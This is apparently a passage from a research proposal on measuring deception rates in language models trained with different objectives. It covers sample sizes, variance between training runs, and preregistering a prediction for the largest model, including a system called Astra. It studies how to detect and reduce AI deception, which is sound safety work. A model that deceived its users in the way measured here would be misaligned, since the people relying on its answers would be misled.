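For rates of 10% and 5%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 responses. Comparing gains between model sizes takes many more. Suppose the loss on outputs leaves 10% deception in both a small and a large model, while the representation objective leaves 7.5% in the small model and 5% in the large one. Detecting that difference in gains would take about 3,700 responses per condition. Detecting a halving of a rate as low as Astra's 0.17% would take about 28,000. These figures assume independent responses, so repeated answers to the same few scenarios would provide less information.

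They also leave out the variation between training runs, which extra responses cannot reduce. If runs varied as much as those of the 27B model on the burglar test, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, distinguishing a 10% rate from a 5% rate would take about 32 runs per condition. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it would take about six per condition, or 48 in total for two methods at four model sizes. That is feasible for a brief activation loss on models up to about 70B, but much less so for reinforcement learning at 405B, where Hollinsworth and colleagues had the budget for only one run per setting.

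The researchers should train the largest model last, after publishing a prediction of its deception rate based on the smaller sizes. A correct prediction across a tenfold increase in parameters would give some reason to extrapolate further. If the prediction failed within a single family, with the data and KL divergence held equal, there would be little basis for applying results from 7B or 70B models to Astra.
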